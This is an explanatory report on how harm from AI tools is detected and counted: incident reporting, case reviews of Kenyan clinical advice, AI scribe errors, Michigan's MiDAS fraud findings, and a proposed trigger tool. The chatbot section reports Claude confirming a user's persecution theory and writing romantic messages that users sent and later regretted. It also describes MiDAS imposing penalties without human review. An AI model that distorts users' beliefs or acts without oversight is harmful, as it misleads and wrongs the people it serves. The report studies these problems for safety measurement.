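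Rebecca Jones, the agency's director of data science and research, says much the same in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. According to Jones, the agency has not received many reports involving AI, and AI is more often reported as having caught the problem.

Staff can recognize many of AI's successes more easily than its failures, so voluntary reports aren't good evidence that AI prevents more harm than it causes. When software finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, the software's role is obvious because the two readings differ. When both miss the fracture, there is nothing to report that day, and if another doctor finds it three weeks later, the report may mention only the radiologist.

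### Reporting channels in 2026

ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to cover errors and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can now use it to report a wrong AI output even if someone caught the error before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a hazard.

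ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, nearly half had encountered one. About 11 people (9%) reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey suggests that such errors are not unusual, but it measures how many people remember an error, not how often errors occur per use, and the respondents may not be typical of hospital staff.

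Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how two US health systems are adapting their incident forms for AI. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag for staff to indicate that AI was involved. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports, and a separate inbox takes problems that aren't about safety. MedStar Health has a similar option on its form, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors center, calls this "a weak solution" because staff often won't connect a problem with AI. MedStar also plans to test its AI tools regularly so that it doesn't have to wait for someone to report a failure.

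A flag makes reports easier to find. Without one, an analyst has to search the text for "AI" or a product name, and the Patient Safety Authority asks staff to include both. But the number of reports involving AI will probably rise when a hospital introduces the flag, even if the number of AI errors stays the same.

Hospitals also have to decide what to report. Jones asks whether it counts as an event when a clinician rejects an AI recommendation because it is inappropriate for the patient. Such a rejection resembles a near miss, but a clinician may see rejecting bad suggestions as a normal part of working with AI.

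In November 2026, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). It is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate the devices in use. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who is authorized to take a device offline.

### Why errors involving AI are harder to report

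Lack of time and fear of blame can discourage any kind of report. AI adds further difficulties. First, the user may not know it was involved. A nurse who sees a risk score in a patient's record may not know whether it comes from a simple checklist or a machine learning model. In the invented example from the discussion of underreporting, staff reported 14 of 100 injuries. If AI had contributed to all 100, but staff recognized its role in only 30% of the cases they reported, about four reports would mention AI.

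AI errors can also be hard to notice. An infusion pump sounds an alarm when it stops, but a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Ratwani describes simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. He also says that MedStar's evaluations of AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a conversation with a patient, found multiple errors in each encounter. Many of these errors may be harmless, but if scribes elsewhere perform similarly, the very few reports in Pennsylvania can cover only a tiny fraction of AI errors.

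Even if somebody later suspects that AI was involved, the evidence may be gone. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes a blood thinner, the AI scribe leaves this out of the draft, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. If the system doesn't keep the draft or the recording, the note will look to a reviewer as if the doctor forgot to ask. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI evaluation program, said at the same event that many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system.

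Economou also warns that AI can repeat one error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes the pattern. Suppose a software update makes an AI scribe omit some drug allergies from its notes, and the omissions injure 50 patients at ten hospitals. If staff report 14% of the injuries, there will be seven reports, fewer than one per hospital. Each may describe a doctor who failed to record an allergy. A national network could connect the seven reports, but only if they name the product and preferably its version, since updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had undergone a version update.

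### Why the number of reports can't rank two products

A regulator with 40 reports of harm from scribe A and 10 from scribe B could wrongly conclude that scribe A is worse, as the table shows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | 40 | 10 |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 uses | 4 | 20 |
| Share of harmful errors that users report | 2% | 20% |
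| Actual harmful errors | 2,000 | 50 |
| Harmful errors per 100,000 uses | 200 | 100 |

Scribe A is twice as dangerous per use as scribe B, but B looks five times as dangerous once the regulator knows the number of uses, because B's users report a much larger share of the harm. The regulator therefore needs to know both how often each scribe is used and what share of the harm is reported. Babic and colleagues lack both figures for the two products that dominate their data. They don't know how often people used either one, and the manufacturers may simply have been unusually diligent about reporting.

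Voluntary reports are also hard to compare over time. In 2021 the makers of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, announced that they had added AI. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had by then received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury over about three years. To find out whether AI made the system more dangerous, an investigator would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version, whether they became more willing to report, and whether AI contributed to the injuries reported after the change.

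Uses should be easier to count for software than for many other products, because software can log each one automatically. Vendors and hospitals would have to share those logs with whoever collects the reports. The share of harm that users report is much harder to measure, because that requires an independent count of the harm.

### Incidents that reach the press

Public databases collect AI incidents from every sector, not just medicine. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,597 incidents on July 27, 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). The database draws on media coverage, so it is likely to miss failures that a company fixes quietly or that never interest a journalist.

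Incident 1697, on the AI Incident Database's front page, is an example of the kind of case the database includes. A former California police officer reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The story had a named product and a guilty plea, and the harm came from deliberate misuse. An AI scribe that leaves a blood thinner out of one patient's note is much less likely to make the news, even if the patient bleeds as a result.

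Well-known companies also appear often in the database. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents to US-listed companies, and 238 of those involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft. This could be because many people use these companies' products, because journalists watch the companies closely, or because their products fail more often. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Chincholikar and Chawla state that their study can't identify the size or even the direction of the bias from missing incidents.

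Chincholikar and Chawla also checked whether the companies had mentioned the 307 incidents in their filings to the US securities regulator within a year. Only four filings identified the specific incident, or 1.3%. This figure compares one selective record with another, so it isn't a capture rate. Companies file these documents to inform investors, and the researchers stress that omitting an incident doesn't imply that a company broke disclosure rules.

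### No measured ratio of reported to actual harm

Nobody has measured what share of the harm involving AI is reported. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no overall estimate of AI-related harm based on a known number of uses, and ECRI says no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. Reviews of AI-assisted cases could count the harm, but researchers would still need to check how much of it had been reported.

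The hospital ratios of events to reports can't be used to estimate how much AI harm goes unreported. Even for ordinary medical harm, they range from about 1 to 89 events per report. Multiplying Babic and colleagues' 943 reports by 7 would give about 6,600 events, and multiplying them by 89 would give about 84,000. Neither would be a meaningful estimate of harm, because 857 of the reports describe malfunctions instead of injuries, and manufacturers follow different reporting rules from hospital staff. The true ratio for AI could be higher than 89 where users rarely notice its errors, or close to 1 for obvious failures that manufacturers have to report.

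## What has been found when AI-assisted decisions were reviewed case by case?

Reviewers of AI-assisted medical cases have found potentially dangerous output in about 4% to 8% of them. In Kenya, researchers also looked for patients injured by the AI's advice and found none. Outside medicine, a review of automated fraud findings in Michigan overturned most of them. Unlike voluntary reports on AI, all these reviews cover a known number of cases. But most of them are much more useful for judging what the software produced than for finding out what happened to the person afterward.

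### 1,469 visits in Kenya

The most detailed review comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe on their own. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to a language model. The model returned advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the clinician could follow or ignore. During the months reviewed, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

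Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review visits in which clinicians had asked the system for advice. Clinicians used the button to request advice in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,500 visits, balanced by age group, in which clinicians had requested the most comprehensive of the four kinds of advice. Thirty of these went into a practice set for the reviewers, and one turned out to be a routine follow-up, which left 1,469.

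For each visit, the reviewers had the notes the clinician sent to the model, the model's advice and the final notes, so they could judge the clinician's plan and the advice separately and see whether the plan changed. They attributed a change to the AI only if it matched something in the advice and differed from the first notes.

Penda recruited the reviewers, 30 Kenyan doctors, from 162 applicants. After a half-day workshop, each scored the 30 practice records, and the researchers compared the scores with a consensus of four of the study's authors, two of whom worked for Penda. All the reviewers passed, but the pass mark was lenient. A reviewer could differ from the consensus on up to half of the answers if each differing answer was only one step away on the scale.

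Only one doctor reviewed each record, except for a random 10% that a second doctor reviewed independently. Agweyu and colleagues report the agreement statistics in a supplement and say in the article that some variability remained. One sign of this is that a single reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns about the advice, when an equal share would have been about one.

| Finding | Visits | Share |
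|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
| Clinician used the advice to remove a risk fully | 67 | 4.6% |
| Clinician used the advice to reduce a risk partly | 51 | 3.5% |
| Advice was potentially harmful, major concern | 37 | 2.5% |
| Advice was potentially harmful, minor concern | 78 | 5.3% |
| Clinician fully adopted harmful advice | 25 | 1.7% |
| Clinician partly adopted harmful advice | 42 | 2.9% |
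| Follow-up found an injury from the advice | 0 | 0% |

According to the abstract, the tool fully removed a risk in 118 visits, but that total includes 51 in which it only reduced the risk. If we count full and partial effects for both benefit and harm, clinicians used the advice to make care safer in 118 visits and adopted harmful advice in 67.

Agweyu and colleagues are concerned that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115) but only 22% of the helpful advice. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns again, they found that many were judgment calls. In most of them, the model had failed to flag something already in the clinician's notes, such as a wrong treatment. A clinician can "adopt" advice like that by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing a plan. The difference in rates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians found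 harmful advice more persuasive, and some of the 67 patients would have received the same care without the AI.

An incident reporting system could not have produced most of these numbers. In 362 visits, clinicians kept a plan that reviewers considered risky even though the model had given helpful advice, and a clinician who thinks the plan is fine would have no reason to report it. In another 48 visits, clinicians received harmful advice and didn't act on it, and they may not have thought that worth reporting.

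Reviewers had safety concerns about nearly five times as many of the clinicians' first notes, written without the AI's help, as AI answers. Counting only the AI's errors is therefore not enough to judge whether patients were better off with the tool. The study can't show this either, because it had no comparison group and clinicians may have pressed the button more often in difficult cases.

The reviewers could judge only what the clinician had written down. If a clinician never asks whether a patient is pregnant, both the model and the reviewer may fail to flag a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) makes this criticism of retrospective reviews in general. In that study, physicians instead examined the same patients independently and judged the care without knowing whether AI was involved. The study also used medical test results.

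It also matters who reviews the cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit in which Penda's own quality team read 100 random cases, could score 99, and judged none of the AI's answers unsafe. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, as the 30 doctors found, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups probably had different standards. If Penda's team objected only to what the doctors called major concerns, the chance of finding none would be about 8%, which would not be very surprising.

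### Harmful advice, adopted advice and injured patients

The Kenyan review found harmful advice in 78 of every 1,000 visits. Clinicians adopted the advice in 46 of every 1,000, and follow-up found no injuries. The tool could therefore be called dangerous in one visit out of 13, or harmless, depending on whether only the first or only the last of these results is quoted. The article mixes up two of the counts when it refers to "115 cases of LLM-induced harmful action", since clinicians did not act on the advice in 48 of them.

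A clinician can follow harmful advice without injuring the patient, because most mistakes in primary care don't cause obvious harm. In one of the Kenyan cases, the clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Many patients who take an antibiotic they don't need will recover as they would have without it. The study's definition of harmful advice was also broad and covered any safety concern a reviewer raised, including tests that didn't suit the patient.

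The count of injuries is the least certain of the three. Penda's quality team looked for injuries in patients' follow-up records and in incident reports, so the count depends partly on voluntary reporting, which misses most harm in hospitals. A patient who got worse and went to a different clinic might not appear in either source.

The number of cases was also small. Finding no injuries among 67 patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 5%. If the sample is typical of all 36,670 consultations in which clinicians used the tool, they adopted harmful advice in about 1,700, and anywhere from zero to about 85 patients could have been injured as a result in three months.

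### Two later studies in the same clinics

In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of the tool, which runs automatically as the clinician fills in the record. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to it, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

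The study was a joint project of Penda and OpenAI. OpenAI, which had a clear interest in the result, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. But the 108 physicians didn't know which visits involved AI or that the study was about AI. They rated a random sample of 5,666 visits and found fewer errors in the AI group at every stage of care. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report for the main study period.

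| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only slightly better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.61 for adverse events in the Harvard study). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, but it makes the absolute rates hard to trust. A stricter panel might have found treatment errors in 70% of visits and a more lenient one in 30%.

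A more serious concern is that the physicians judged the care from the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, could come from better documentation of the same care.

The tool's signals were only a rough guide to quality. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green one.

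Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' later behavior can also be a misleading measure of quality. They were less likely to look for care elsewhere if the physicians thought they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think some patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted.

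Penda also had a voluntary reporting system, which received 12 patient safety reports over the ten weeks, seven of them about patients in the AI group. The AI's advice didn't create a new danger in any of the seven, but in three the AI failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. Korom and colleagues don't count these three as harm caused by the AI, much as the Global Trigger Tool leaves out harm from omissions.

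One of the seven reports concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. A review that counted only harmful output would miss this case, because the advice was right and the failure was in how it reached the clinician.

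Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the new version helped patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health organization, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Several Penda employees were again among the authors.

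The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned their 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14 to ask about signs of treatment failure, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or an unplanned trip to hospital. Physicians then judged each event. This method is much better at finding injured patients than searching for incident reports, because it doesn't depend on a clinician recognizing the harm.

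Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

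The trial therefore rules out a large effect on treatment failure but not a modest benefit. Its planners had expected the tool to halve failures, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues report that more than 100,000 patients might be needed to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

Six patients died during the trial and 27 were admitted to hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the AI. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, this result is still compatible with a true risk of serious harm from the AI of up to about 8 in 10,000. At Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, a risk of that size would mean about 300 seriously harmed patients. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference between the groups does not prove the tool is equally safe.

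In the trial, physicians also reviewed case by case 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. They rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, a total of 4.2%. The drop from 7.8% in 2024 can't show that the tool became safer, because the later review covered only red alerts and used different reviewers and questions.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, and the physicians thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716. The physicians had rated 918 of the outputs safe, so in at least 439 of those 716 cases the clinician did not fully follow safe advice. Not fully following safe advice was therefore a much more common problem in these cases than receiving unsafe advice. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the balance could be different with another one.

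### Errors in AI-written notes

Doctors are supposed to correct an AI scribe's draft before they sign it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for errors. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and the last column below shows those rated 4 or 5.

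| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Share | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Invented something nobody said | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Included something said in the visit but got it wrong | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Showed bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

About a third of the drafts had at least one error that the doctor thought carried some risk, and 19 (5.3%) had one rated 4 or 5. One of these 19 wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common error, but invented details were more likely to be dangerous.

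The doctors checked notes from their own visits, usually within a few hours, so they could catch omissions that an outside reviewer couldn't detect from the note alone, such as a patient's mention of weight loss. But a doctor who had forgotten the remark wouldn't notice that it was missing, and Taylor and colleagues didn't compare the drafts with recordings. The doctors were also volunteers, and most checked fewer than the 20 notes the project had asked for.

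These are errors in drafts, so they correspond to harmful advice in the Kenyan review, not to adopted advice. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, of which doctors had signed 143 (15%) unedited. If doctors were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as any other, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 in the pilot, would have entered the record unedited with a dangerous error. The total number of notes that entered the record with a dangerous error could be lower, because doctors probably edit bad drafts more often, or higher, because a doctor can change one sentence and overlook the error in the next. Nobody followed the patients to see whether any error injured them.

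Studies that count errors per sentence report much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-generated notes. Clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and considered 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. In a note of 30 sentences, with errors scattered at random, this rate would mean a 36% chance of at least one invention and an 18% chance of a serious one. A hospital comparing two scribes therefore needs to check whether the error rates are per sentence or per note.

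*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six AI scribes for primary care in 2025. All six omitted some information, and none was consistently free of errors.

Some errors in the notes begin as human mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note and the other repeated 12. The scribes were most likely to repeat mistakes in interpreting the patient's words. One repeated 8 of these 10 mistakes and the other repeated all 10. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of noticing such a mistake, and a reviewer would need the recording and a second interpreter to find it. The researchers could count the mistakes only because they had scripted them.

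### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency carried out a much larger review of decisions made by a computer system called MiDAS. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS checked benefit claims for signs of fraud. In many cases it issued both the fraud finding and the penalty without any human involvement.

In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases the state had re-examined. That figure comes from 22,427 reviewed cases, in which the agency upheld 1,462 fraud findings and overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017).

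The 93% figure is correct for that first batch, but the final rate was lower. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed all 62,784 cases in which the person had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, as it reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who handled the case | Cases | Findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
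| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency overturned about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Findings that had also gone to an investigator were wrong less often, but nearly half of them were still wrong, so having a person involved was not enough to make the decisions reliable. We can't use the difference to work out how many mistakes investigators prevented, because the program may have sent them a different kind of case.

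Much of the problem came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals from the cases with some staff involvement, and the agency had averaged wages this way in 72% of them. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in January and February, lost her job and claimed benefits in March. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working in March while claiming to be unemployed. Reviewers could have spotted this pattern in a few dozen cases, but each person who received a penalty saw only their own letter.

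A person whose fraud finding was overturned may still have been overpaid. The agency asked first whether it had overpaid the person and then whether the person had intended to commit fraud. It says that in most of the reversals it had overpaid someone who hadn't intended fraud. In the wage-averaging cases, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do. So the review shows only that the evidence didn't support most of the fraud findings.

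As in Kenya, the number of wrong decisions was very different from the number of measurable losses. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the 6,872 reversals. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. Refunds for the whole review came to more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million in January 2024 for about 3,000 people who had sued.

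Like voluntary reports in a hospital, appeals revealed an error only if someone complained. People had appealed in just 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The later review overturned roughly nine findings for every case that had gone to appeal, so the number of appeals was a poor guide to how many people the system had wronged. However, the outcomes of those appeals gave a good early idea of the error rate. Michigan's auditor general found in February 2016 that appeals had upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings, close to the 7% upheld in the first batch of the review.

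### Reviewing chatbot conversations

AI developers can review far more cases than a hospital or a state agency because they store users' conversations and can analyze them with software. Two published examples are OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude by researchers from the company and two other institutions.

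OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress:

| What the software looks for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of the two suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people.

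These figures describe users' state of mind and don't measure harm from the chatbot. A person who mentions suicidal plans may get a good reply and call a helpline. OpenAI estimates that an update to the model reduced undesirable replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't say what share of replies in ordinary use were undesirable before or after. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% would both fit. Its clinicians agreed on what counts as a desirable reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

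As with hospital records, many flags are false when the condition is rare, a problem OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 16 of every 10,000 users, about 10 of them wrongly. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

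Sharma and colleagues had software rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the potential to lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. In some conversations Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution, and in others it wrote complete romantic messages that the user appeared to send. The most common severe form, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

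The word "potential" matters because the researchers counted risky output, like the 115 harmful answers in Kenya. They could sometimes see that a user had acted on it. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that they regretted it. One wrote, "it wasn't me". But most users don't return to say what happened next, and privacy rules limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could not see a belief that grew over weeks of separate chats. OpenAI described a similar difficulty in 2026, writing that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

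User feedback would have been a poor substitute for the review. Both companies' chatbots have buttons for rating a reply, which work as a simple form of voluntary reporting. In Claude's feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the software flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A developer who looked for harm only among complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations.

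## What would a trigger tool for AI-assisted decisions look like?

A trigger tool for AI-assisted decisions would work much like the one hospitals use for harm in general. Reviewers would draw a random sample of decisions, search it for clues that something had gone wrong, and ask experts to judge the suspicious cases. Nobody appears to have published or validated such a tool for harm involving AI, so the design here is hypothetical, although researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

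The closest published work is a plan for checking one piece of software before a hospital uses it. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* (Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. If the predicted chance is below 5%, the software advises emergency doctors not to take the test. The researchers plan to run it on past patients at a Dutch hospital and find those who had bacteria in their blood but for whom it would have advised against testing. Two reviewers will separately judge how skipping the test could have affected each patient's antibiotics, other tests and recovery. The researchers expect about 0.6% of cases to need review, because about 11% of cultures are positive and the software misses fewer than 5% of those.

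The plan has no results yet. Doctors tested all of these patients, so the reviewers will have to imagine what would have happened without the tests. A trigger tool would instead examine decisions that people actually made with AI and what happened next.

### What a reviewer needs to see

If an AI scribe leaves a patient's blood thinner out of a note, as in the earlier example, another doctor may later prescribe a drug that makes her bleed. To work out what went wrong, a reviewer would need to know what the patient said, what the scribe wrote, which version of the scribe the clinic was using, what the first doctor changed before signing, and what happened to the patient afterward.

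Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard way to keep this information, called MedLog. They modeled it on syslog, a protocol that computer systems use to record events. Each time a medical AI model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields:

- a header with the time and an identification number
- the model and its version
- the user
- the patient or insurance claim that the output concerns
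- the inputs
- internal working, such as reasoning steps
- the output
- outcomes
- feedback from the user

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. The San Diego trial shows why a hospital has to store a model's output instead of running the model again later. A language model there answered the same questions about the same patients several times. When asked whether a note meant that the patient had already left the hospital, it gave inconsistent answers for 37% of patients.

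The Swiss trial shows that a log can reveal dangers that staff are unlikely to report. An intensive care unit in Bern used a model that warns of organ failure. For patients who were about to deteriorate, the model predicted an average risk of 18% if they had a recent laboratory test, but only 1% if their last test was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to use a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A nurse who saw the low score would have been reassured and had no reason to file a report.

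For counting harm, the weakest part of MedLog is the outcomes field, which covers both what the person did with the output and what happened to the patient. Noori and colleagues ask hospitals to fill it in only "when feasible", because the information is often in a different system. Studies of AI tools often leave out this information too. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that compared such tools with ordinary care. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, and only two specified in advance which safety outcomes they would measure.

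Saving the person's own plan before they see the AI's answer would also help. Agweyu and colleagues could tell which changes came from the AI because Kenyan clinicians wrote their notes before asking it for advice. When an AI scribe writes the first draft, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

### Drawing two samples

The sample has to come from a complete list of decisions, because the ones that staff remember or report are not typical. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that each health system keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools. Reviewers would use the inventory to find the relevant logs, then sample from the decisions recorded in them.

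Reviewers should sample whole cases rather than individual log records, because one decision can involve many runs of a model. In Bern, MedLog produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, an average of more than 1,000 each, and a random sample of those records would come largely from the patients who stayed longest. A case would be a hospital stay for a warning system like the one in Bern, a visit for a scribe, and a claim for a benefits program. As with the Global Trigger Tool, reviewers should also wait at least a month before reviewing a case, so that harm has time to appear.

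They need a second sample of similar decisions that people made without AI, reviewed using the same triggers and standards. Otherwise they could not tell whether the AI had increased or reduced harm.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups of cases are alike, but people may use AI more often for difficult cases. The best solution is to decide at random who gets the tool, as Penda Health did with its clinicians. If everyone already uses it, a hospital could switch it off for randomly chosen weeks. One of the US studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed alternated periods with the tool on and off over about two months.

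### Choosing the triggers

For patients, reviewers could keep many of the Global Trigger Tool's triggers, such as the use of naloxone or a return to the operating room. They would add others that reflect how people use AI.

| Trigger | Why it may point to harm | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects an AI output after acting on it | They may have noticed a mistake too late | New information arrived in the meantime |
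| An appeal reverses the decision | The evidence may never have supported it | The person sent in documents that the agency had not seen |
| The patient returns unexpectedly and needs admission | The first visit may have missed the diagnosis | The disease got worse despite good care |
| A doctor amends a signed note | The note may have contained a wrong drug or dose | The doctor added a test result |
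| A team rolls back a change to its code | The change may have broken the program | The team redesigned that part |
| The AI gives a low risk score and the patient then deteriorates | The score may have falsely reassured staff | Nobody could have predicted the problem |

The first trigger has a precedent in hospital ordering systems. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for orders that a clinician cancels and quickly replaces with slightly different ones. For example, a doctor might order a drug three times a day, cancel the order ten minutes later, and reorder it twice a day. To check whether such changes are corrections, researchers phone the clinician within six hours. Of 151 frequency changes they investigated, 130 (86%) were the kind of error they were looking for.

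The phone calls also reveal causes that a log can't show. In the interviews, interruptions explained 81% of the cases in which doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient. Clicking on the neighboring name in a list, which people had assumed was the main cause, explained only 11%. A hospital could call doctors in the same way to ask why an AI suggestion had seemed right at the time.

However, this method finds near misses, because the clinician corrects the order before it reaches the patient. It also excludes computer-generated orders. To find harm from AI, reviewers would have to include those orders and look for corrections made after the patient received the drug.

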